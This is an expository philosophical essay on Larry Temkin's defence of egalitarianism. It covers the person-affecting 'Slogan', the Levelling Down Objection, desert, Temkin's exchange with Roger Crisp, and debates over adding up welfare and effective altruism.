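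A person can agree with Broome here and still reject the Slogan. The principle of personal good concerns which outcome is better all things considered, while the Slogan covers every respect in which outcomes can differ. Someone might think the second afterlife better overall, because the sinners gain so much, but worse with regard to justice. An outcome can likewise be better overall but worse with regard to equality. In the earlier two-person formula, the principle of personal good allows any weight *k* from zero up to but not including 1, whereas the Slogan excludes every positive *k*. Parfit's Moderates can therefore accept Broome's principle, and the Levelling Down Objection needs a stronger premise.

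### What is good for people and what makes outcomes good

The Slogan connects the theory of self-interest, which concerns what is good or bad for a person, with the theory of outcomes, which concerns what makes an outcome good or bad. Temkin thinks philosophers have often confused the two. According to the Slogan, nothing can make an outcome good or bad unless it is good or bad for someone. Temkin asks whether any standard account of welfare supports this claim.

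The mental state theory holds that only conscious states, such as pleasure and pain, are good or bad in themselves. Temkin thinks it may be right about self-interest, since it is plausible that nothing is good for me unless it affects my experience. He thinks it is wrong about outcomes, because it implies that justice, freedom and rights have value only through their effects on experience. Anyone who agrees with him on both points has to give up the Slogan. But the classical utilitarians accepted the theory about both self-interest and outcomes, and people who do so today can keep the Slogan without contradiction. Temkin can only ask them to reconsider the ideals their theory leaves out.

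The desire-fulfilment theory holds that a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants. Parfit raised a difficulty for it with a case in which I meet a stranger who has what people think is a fatal disease, and I strongly want him to recover. He recovers long after I have forgotten him. It is implausible that his recovery makes my life go better, so we may want to count only desires about our own lives. Temkin adds another case. Jean has a strong desire that certain graves be well tended and a much weaker desire for some sun-tan oil. Liz can satisfy either desire with equal ease and has no duty to provide the oil. Most people think it would be better if Liz tended the graves.

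If only desires about one's own life affect one's welfare, as the stranger example suggests, then Jean gains nothing when Liz tends the graves. But the outcome still seems better. Temkin concludes that fulfilling other desires can make an outcome better without making anyone better off, which contradicts the Slogan.

Robert Shaver, in *Welfare and Outcome* (2002), points out that the two cases also differ because my desire about the stranger is in the past, while Jean still cares about the graves. Perhaps the stranger's recovery does not benefit me because I no longer have the desire. We could then exclude past desires from a person's welfare but keep present desires about other people and things, so that tending the graves is good for Jean and no longer counts against the Slogan. This answers Temkin's argument as he gives it, but philosophers have other reasons for doubting that every present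 desire bears on welfare. If I met the stranger this morning and he recovers this afternoon without my hearing of it, it is still odd to say that my life has improved.

Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, proposes sorting these desires by asking for whose sake a person has them. I can want my child to win an award for the child's sake or for my own. If only what we want for our own sake is good for us, Temkin's description of Jean's case is incomplete. She may want the graves tended because they are part of her life's work, in which case she benefits. If she wants it purely for the sake of the dead, Temkin's conclusion follows, provided we still think Liz should choose the graves. Some people may instead prefer the sun-tan oil, since it would benefit someone.

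Defenders of the Slogan could also widen it beyond welfare. Shaver notes that the philosopher Peter Railton distinguishes a person's good from her welfare, and fulfilling Jean's wish might add to the first without adding to the second. McKerlie had suggested a different revision in his notice of Temkin's book, on which an outcome is better only if someone's life contains more that is objectively valuable, whether or not this is in the person's interest. Equality is not a feature of any single life, so it would not count. Shaver finds it unclear why we should judge outcomes only by what individual lives contain if some relations between people are objectively valuable.

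### Whether equality can be good for people

On an objective list theory, some things, perhaps including knowledge, friendship or freedom, are good for people whatever they feel or want. Defenders of the Slogan can use such a theory to reconcile it with many of the ideals that seem to conflict with it, by holding that injustice or a loss of freedom is always bad for someone. But Temkin argues that this saves the Slogan "only by robbing it of its teeth", because an egalitarian can also put equality on the list and say that inequality is bad for the people who are worse off. Broome takes this position in *Weighing Goods*. Levelling down would then be better for someone in one respect, and the Slogan would not count against it.

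Something similar happens if we count people's deepest commitments as part of their welfare. In an example by the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, basketball fans each freely pay twenty-five cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up rich. Nobody else seems worse off, so there seems to be no ground for objecting. Temkin answers that the result is worse for anyone whose deepest projects include advancing equality. This is a fair reply to Nozick's admirers, but a poor basis for Temkin's own view, because inequality would then be bad only where someone cared about it. In Parfit's Divided World, where neither half of the population knows about the other, there might be no such person.

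So if the Slogan's defenders understand welfare narrowly, the Slogan rules out ideals that most people accept, but if they understand it broadly, they need a reason for leaving equality out. Ramsay (2005), in *Teleological Egalitarianism vs. the Slogan*, argues that there is such a reason, because we can understand freedom, autonomy, virtue and rights in terms of how they affect people but cannot do the same for equality of outcome. This is plausible. A prisoner who becomes free has gained something, even if she would have chosen to stay in her cell. The worse off gain nothing comparable from levelling down, as Parfit had argued. Temkin is right that the Slogan does not settle what counts as welfare, but its defenders can use Ramsay's distinction to argue for that separately.

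Ramsay also argues that the Slogan can accommodate desert, because it leaves open how much weight we give to different people's gains and losses. We could give a sinner's gains less weight than a saint's. This explains why we should help the saint if we can help only one of them, but it does not explain Temkin's judgment about the afterlives. If each sinner's gain of 130 units has a small positive weight, the second afterlife is better. If the weight is zero, the two are equally good. The second afterlife is worse only if the weight is negative, but then an outcome can be worse even though it is worse for nobody, which the Slogan rules out. So the Slogan allows the wicked a weaker claim to benefits, but it is incompatible with the view that their prospering is bad.

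Refuting the Slogan might also not answer the Levelling Down Objection. *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism* (2001) argues that the objection is best understood as resting on a position other than the Slogan, which lets us reject egalitarianism and still accept many ideals that are not about effects on people. If so, a critic could agree with Temkin about the saints and sinners and still find levelling down pointless, but she would still have to explain why desert can make an outcome better without benefiting anyone when equality cannot.

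### If nobody deserves anything

The saints and sinners are Temkin's best case against the Slogan once it is restricted to comparing outcomes with the same people, so it matters how many people can reasonably dismiss the example. Someone who thinks that desert is an illusion will see nothing bad in the sinners' good fortune, but whether she can dismiss the example depends on why she rejects desert. If, like Parfit, she objects only that we lack the necessary free will, she can admit that it would be bad for mass murderers to fare better than saints if we had it, and the example still counts against the Slogan. If she rejects desert because it benefits nobody, she won't admit this, and the example gives her no reason to change her mind.

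Against her, Temkin has to rely on cases that don't involve desert. The Non-Identity Problem gives her a reason to restrict the Slogan, not to abandon it. The case of Jean's graves suits his purpose better, but the judgment about it is less firm and depends on what Jean wants and why. Temkin also mentions lies and broken promises that harm no one. He believes most people who think such acts wrong would agree that they make an outcome worse in one respect. She can reply that the wrongness of an act is a reason not to do it but doesn't make the outcome any worse. None of these cases forces her to give up the restricted Slogan, but they give her no positive reason to believe it.

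This is unfortunate for Temkin, because people who reject desert ought to be among his natural allies. He objects only to undeserved inequality, and if nobody deserves anything, all inequality is undeserved. People who reject desert would therefore find the most unfairness in the world if they accepted his view of equality, but they are also the most able to resist his best argument against the Slogan.

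## Is welfare all that matters? The 2003 exchange with Roger Crisp and after

Roger Crisp's "Equality, Priority, and Compassion" rejected both egalitarianism and prioritarianism. Temkin replied in the same issue of *Ethics*, in July 2003, with "Egalitarianism Defended," although the objection that paper ends with is Parfit's. Crisp responded that October in "Egalitarianism and Compassion." Crisp and Temkin disagreed about whether fairness still matters among people who are all doing well, and about whether anything besides welfare can make an outcome better.

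### Compassion and the Beverly Hills case

Crisp thinks we should favour the worse off only if they are badly off. To work out what justice requires, he imagines an impartial spectator who feels compassion for people until their lives are good enough. Non-trivial benefits to people below that threshold have absolute priority over benefits to anyone above it, and they matter more the worse off the recipients are. Above the threshold, nobody has priority over anybody else. Crisp takes the idea of a threshold from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who had argued that what matters about money is that everyone has enough.

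In Crisp's Beverly Hills case, we can give fine wine either to 10 Rich people, whose welfare would rise from 80 to 82, or to 10,000 Super-rich people, whose welfare would rise from 90 to 92. Crisp finds it somewhat absurd to insist on helping the Rich. He also concludes, more strongly, that the Rich have no priority at all.

The stronger conclusion doesn't follow, as the earlier prioritarian shows. She scores each life by the square root of its welfare, so the wine adds about 0.111 to a Rich person's score and 0.105 to a Super-rich person's. She therefore gives the Rich slightly more priority. But she still prefers to help the Super-rich, because there are so many of them that their total score rises by about 1,048, compared with 1.1 for the Rich. To test whether priority disappears, we should compare one person from each group. It is then much less clear that it makes no difference whom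 we help.

Temkin suspects that the names mislead people into thinking about film stars' incomes and so assuming that both groups are equally well off. He also suggests that an egalitarian could share Crisp's reaction. In the real world both groups are far above the median, so which of two people gains two units makes no difference to the aspect of inequality that measures total distance from the median.

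Crisp replied that he meant Beverly Hills to be a whole world, as if a god were raining wine on its only inhabitants. His reply seems right. The median in that world is 90, and the distances from it add up to 100, which falls to 80 if the Rich get the wine and rises to 120 if the Super-rich do. So egalitarians do have a reason to favour the Rich, and they need to defend it.

### The two daughters

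Temkin defends it with a case about his daughters, Andrea and Becky. Both have deep friendships, fantastic careers and long, healthy lives ahead of them, but Andrea is a little better off in every way. She is also luckier, finding a $20 bill on every weekly walk, while Becky, who walks more often and looks just as carefully, never finds one. If Temkin saw a bill on the path, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed and then let Becky find it. He would do this because Becky is worse off than her sister through no fault or choice of her own. He feels no compassion for her, since her life is excellent.

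Crisp agrees that Becky should find the money, but only because it would be kinder and more efficient, since the novelty would thrill her more. If both would enjoy it equally, this explanation no longer applies. Many people would probably still favour Becky, which counts against Crisp's threshold. But prioritarians would favour her too, so the case does not yet support equality in particular.

Crisp then changed the example so that the two views give different answers. Temkin cannot arrange for Becky to find the bill, and a bad back stops him from picking it up, but he can kick it into a stream before Andrea gets there. On Temkin's view there is some reason to do so, which Crisp could not accept. This is levelling down on a tiny scale, and Temkin can answer as before that the kick would be better in one respect but worse overall. Still, the two versions together suit prioritarianism best,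 since prioritarians would let Becky have the money and see nothing good in destroying it.

Another variation, from Temkin's article, favours egalitarians. He places his daughters among millions of equally deserving people and describes three situations. In the first, both daughters are by far the best off. In the second, both are by far the worst off. In the third, Andrea is the best off of all and Becky the worst off. Becky's level is the same in all three, so a prioritarian thinks it equally desirable in each that she find the money. Temkin thinks it more desirable when she is at the bottom than when both sisters are at the top, and he thinks her claim over Andrea is strongest when Andrea is at the top and she is at the bottom. He accepts that not everyone shares these intuitions. Anyone who shares them cares about how people compare, and not only about how badly off they are.

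Crisp also tried to explain such intuitions away. He imagines a hunter-gatherer who finds no berries and gets angry at a companion who finds many. The anger would fade if the companion dropped them all in a pond. The hunter-gatherer later feels the same anger on behalf of his children, and then of strangers, until it becomes a principle of fairness. Temkin had objected to an earlier version of this story, arguing that we sympathise with people's grievances only when we find them reasonable. Crisp replied that he meant a more primitive, non-rational sympathy. His story may be true, but compassion presumably has natural origins too, and he would have to show why such origins discredit fairness but not his own principle.

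### From the Slogan to a wider principle

Crisp found Temkin's arguments against the Slogan persuasive but still accepted the Levelling Down Objection. He thought the objection rested on a wide person-affecting principle. Temkin says Nils Holtug and others also favour principles of this kind. On a wide principle, we look at how well people fare in each outcome, even if they are different people, whereas on the Slogan, which is narrow, we look at how each particular person fares in both outcomes.

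This solves the Non-Identity Problem. In the earlier example, the children conceived early are at 60 and those conceived later would be at 95, so people fare worse under the first policy even though it is worse for nobody in particular. But a wide principle does not help with the saints and sinners. The saints fare equally well in both afterlives and the sinners fare much better in the second, so the principle gives us no basis for calling the second worse in any respect.

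A wide principle is also harder to state than it looks. *The Person Affecting Restriction* describes a version for populations of equal size, on which one outcome can be better than another only if someone in it has a higher level of welfare than someone in the other. On this version, a fall from (100, 200) to (100, 100) cannot count as an improvement. But a fall from (100, 200) to (100, 150) can, because the person at 150 has more than the person at 100 had before the fall. Critics of levelling down need a stricter version that compares the worst off in one outcome with the worst off in the other, the next worst off with the next worst off, and so on.

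Temkin's main complaint about all such principles is that they leave no room for impersonal ideals, whose value lies at least partly beyond what they add to anyone's welfare. He is willing to grant that only sentient individuals are proper objects of moral concern, but it doesn't follow that only their welfare matters, because people are also the source of other values. Justice, promise-keeping and knowledge of the truth all require minds, but Temkin thinks their value is more than the welfare they produce. He also counts friendship, love, beauty, duty and virtue among these ideals.

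Crisp answered that most of these ideals are "mixed", since they obviously contribute to people's welfare. He asked why anything beyond that contribution should matter to us if it makes no difference to anyone's life. This is a reasonable challenge, but it comes close to asking again for whom an outcome is better. Someone who thinks it matters that a scientist's theory is true, and not just that she enjoys believing it, will feel little pressure to give that up. Equality is more vulnerable to Crisp's challenge, because on Temkin's account its value lies wholly in how people compare.

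### Whether desert can be the only exception

Crisp's own principle, which he called the welfarist restriction, applies only when the same people will exist whatever we choose. If a feature of an outcome makes someone undeservedly worse off, it cannot count in the outcome's favour, except to the extent that it makes someone else better off and that gain is not undeserved. Under this principle, nothing counts in favour of levelling down. But we can still object to the sinners' good fortune, because they would not be undeservedly worse off without it.

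Temkin thought the references to desert were ad hoc. He could understand believing in no impersonal ideals, or in many, but not in exactly one. If Crisp can insert "undeservedly", an egalitarian can insert "or comparatively unfairly", and the restriction no longer counts against equality. Temkin also regarded Crisp's restriction as a version of the Slogan tailored to avoid his own two main counterexamples.

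Crisp explained that he had included desert so that readers who believe in it could accept his argument too. He finds desert problematic because it relies on assumptions about free will that philosophers have not established. He hoped that people would first use the restriction to reject equality, to which they are less attached than to desert, then remove its reference to desert and use it to reject desert as well.

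This clears Crisp of inconsistency, but his restriction faces a problem whether or not it mentions desert. If it does, he still has to give Temkin a reason for making only one exception. If it doesn't, he has to deny that there is anything bad about murderers faring better than saints. Without desert, he would also lose his reply to one of Temkin's examples, in which John is miserable either because he chose foolishly or because a branch fell on him. Temkin argued that only fairness explains why we feel a stronger pull to help John in the second case. Crisp replied that desert explains it, though he also doubted whether the two cases really differ.

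Brett Doran's *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism* offers a better answer to Temkin's challenge, because it allows many impersonal ideals. Doran assumes that the Slogan is false and proposes a Principle of Person-Relevance, on which such ideals are plausible when people's wilful behaviour generates and determines the ideals' value. For example, what people deserve depends on what they have willingly done, and a promise binds because someone chose to make it. Virtue, autonomy and the effort to perfect oneself also meet this condition. Equality does not, because egalitarians object when one person is born blind and another sighted, although neither has done anything.

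An egalitarian can reply that she does consider behaviour, since she objects only to inequalities that people have not brought on themselves. Doran answers that this part of her view just repeats the ideal of desert. The distinctive claim of egalitarianism is that unequal outcomes are unfair even when we ignore everyone's behaviour.

Temkin had complained that without the Slogan his opponents have only a heartfelt denial. Doran's principle gives them a better reply, because it explains how someone could object to the sinners' bliss and still see nothing good in blinding the sighted. It is less clear that the principle gives egalitarians a reason to change their minds. They think that being worse off through bad luck is unfair because nobody's behaviour accounts for it, so a principle that allows only values created by behaviour already rules out their view. Doran does not offer it as a proof,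 and presents it partly as an explanation of why the Levelling Down Objection still seems powerful to people who have rejected the Slogan.

Temkin supports his view with an example in which a few people happen to eat some rare berries that make them immortal. A child who will die protests that it isn't fair, because her friend Katie will live for ever. Temkin thinks that the child is right, and that the unfairness is bad even though the berries have harmed nobody. A prioritarian could reply that we only wish the child had some berries too. To exclude that explanation, we can suppose that there are none left, and ask whether it would have been in any way better if Katie had never found hers. Some people will say yes, but this question raises the Levelling Down Objection again, and those who already found that objection convincing are unlikely to agree.

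### Adding up welfare

The dispute matters to anyone who sets priorities by adding up welfare. Suppose Becky's welfare is 80 and rises by 1 unit, and the only other person is at either 40 or 120. The last row of the table uses the earlier formula, total welfare minus *k* times the gap, with *k* = 0.5.

| Increase in value when Becky gains 1 | Other person at 40 | Other person at 120 |
|---|---|---|
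| Total welfare | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of square roots (prioritarian) | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Total minus half the gap (egalitarian) | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Prioritarians and those who count total welfare give Becky's gain the same value in both cases. Both can assess a programme by looking only at the people it affects. Egalitarians also have to know how everyone else is doing, because the same gain narrows a gap in one case and widens it in the other.

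People who rank outcomes by total welfare could appeal to the Slogan to defend their indifference to inequality. Temkin's arguments undermine this defence but do not refute the ranking, which itself conflicts with the Slogan. Suppose we can add an eleventh person at 50 to a population of ten people at 100, without affecting the ten. Total welfare would rise from 1,000 to 1,050, so the outcome would be better on the total view. But it would be no better for the original ten, and most philosophers doubt that it would be better for the eleventh. *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question* reports that the most popular view is probably that existence cannot be better or worse for a person than non-existence. Parfit concludes that, on a narrow principle, it could not be in itself better if more people existed with lives worth living.

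Many people who think it is good to create happy people therefore reject the idea behind the Slogan. Holtug (2004), in *Person-affecting moralities*, describes views on which welfare is good whether it comes from benefiting existing people or from creating new ones. Some writers associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good, argue for such a view. *It's good to create happy people* points out that if an act could be bad only by leaving someone worse off, nothing would be bad about a machine that creates babies over a furnace, since the babies would not otherwise have existed. *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* argues that we must give up either the claim that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone or the claim that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing.

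Someone who gives up the claim about existence can keep both the Slogan and the total view. Anyone who keeps that claim and counts added lives as an improvement cannot also dismiss equality because it benefits no one. She could restrict the Slogan to cases where the same people exist, or she could hold that only welfare has value, whoever has it. The second position is consistent, and it explains why a new happy life counts when equality does not, since the life contains welfare and equality as such contains none. But Temkin denies that only welfare has value, and she would need an argument for it that does not depend on the Slogan.

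### Helping only some of the poor

Egalitarians face a practical difficulty of their own. Temkin thinks the real world resembles a situation in which 99 people are at welfare level 50 and one is at 100. He worried that the most we can realistically hope for is to raise some of the poor and leave the rest behind. If we raise 49 of the 99 to 100, total welfare increases by 2,450. But the sum of complaints, measured relative to the average, grows from 49.5 to 1,250, and Temkin thought inequality would almost certainly be worse once we had considered all its aspects.

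He would help them anyway, because equality is only one of the things that matter, but the justification would have to change. People usually defend aid to the poor in the name of equality. Here the defense would rest on other ideals, such as relieving suffering or giving priority to the worse off.

Temkin also came to doubt that we face this choice. The philosopher Thomas Pogge had given him figures from the late 1990s suggesting that 0.5 per cent of the income of the world's top fifth of earners would more than double the income of the bottom fifth. According to the United Nations, less than 4 per cent of the combined wealth of the 225 richest people would pay for basic education, basic health care, adequate food and safe water for everyone. If the rich can help all the poor at so little cost to themselves, egalitarians can support such aid without reservation. The difficulty remains for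 a donor who can afford to help only a few.

### Temkin's later work and the effective altruists

Temkin raises a different doubt about adding up welfare in his book *Rethinking the Good* (2012). In a short article of the same title based on the book, Temkin (2014) compares two very long lives. One has fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, which the victim later forgets, while the other has sixteen bites a month and no torture. He reports that well over 95 per cent of the thousands of people he has asked prefer the life without torture, however long the two lives last.

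Simple addition gives a different answer. If, for illustration, a day of torture is 1,000 times as bad as a mosquito bite, then two years of torture are as bad as 730,000 bites, and the life with torture is better if the lives last longer than about 61,000 years. Temkin does not reject addition altogether. Most people also think that a slightly milder pain is worse if it lasts several times as long, which suggests that addition is plausible when pains are similar in intensity. He argues that these two judgments conflict with the transitivity of "better than", the principle that if one life is better than another, it must also be better than every life that the other one surpasses. He compares himself to a juggler who has to drop one of several precious balls and can't decide which.

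In the book, Temkin also argues for a Narrow Person-Affecting View, which in its simplest form says that one outcome can be better than another only if someone fares better in it (Ross 2015, *Rethinking the person-affecting principle*). This is surprising given his earlier work, because the view resembles the Slogan. However, a pluralist can accept it as one consideration among several, whereas the Slogan excludes every ideal that does not benefit anyone. Ross argues that all of Temkin's formulations face serious problems. In *Reply to Horta*, Temkin (2014) grants that people might find other person-affecting principles plausible.

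Temkin applied his doubts about additive reasoning to charity in a 2019 article, "Being Good in a World of Need". In one of his cases, a woman named Uhuru sees a child drowning in a reservoir. If she stops to take off her watch, the child will suffer brain damage. If she doesn't, the watch will leak a tiny amount of poison into water that a million people drink. *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, a reply from the University of St Andrews, puts the burden on the child at 10,000 and on each drinker at 1. Someone who simply adds up burdens thinks the outcome is better if Uhuru takes off her watch, because the drinkers' total burden would be a million. Temkin thinks it is generally better to spread burdens thinly over many people than to let a smaller total fall heavily on one, so on his view the outcome is better if she dives in at once. But if 30,000 rescuers do the same, each drinker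 bears a burden of 30,000, and the rescuers together have made things worse.

The reply argues that effective altruists need not accept Temkin's principle about spreading burdens, because it conflicts with impartiality. Suppose ten people are at levels 1 to 10. In the alternative, the first nine each gain 2 units and the tenth falls from 10 to 2, so the levels run from 2 to 11. Every rank is 1 unit higher, so the alternative is better overall if it doesn't matter who occupies which position. Temkin's principle implies that it is worse, because one person loses 8 units so that the others can gain 2 each.

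According to the reply, effective altruists also don't need to add up welfare. They only have to assume that each outcome has a definite degree of goodness that does not depend on the alternatives. They could give extra weight to the worst off, or hold that no number of trivial pleasures is worth as much as a flourishing life. This concession is important because the total-minus-gap formula meets the same conditions. It gives each outcome a definite value that does not depend on who occupies which position, so an effective altruist could adopt it. Desert fits less easily into this form of impartiality, because it matters whether the saint or the sinner is at the higher level. Crisp's restriction, by contrast, leaves room for desert but not for equality.

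Temkin expanded the article into a book of the same name in 2022. A review, *Being Good in a World of Need*, describes the book's central thesis as a warning that contributing to global aid is more ethically troubling than some influential writers, including Temkin himself, had suggested. But O'Brien (2025), another review with the same title, reports that Temkin thinks rich people plainly have obligations to people in need, though, unlike many effective altruists, he finds it far from clear what those obligations are. In a 2018 message that the St Andrews reply quotes, he wrote that pursuing the effective altruists' project is likely to be "both permissible and laudable", but that a truly good person would not always be motivated by it.
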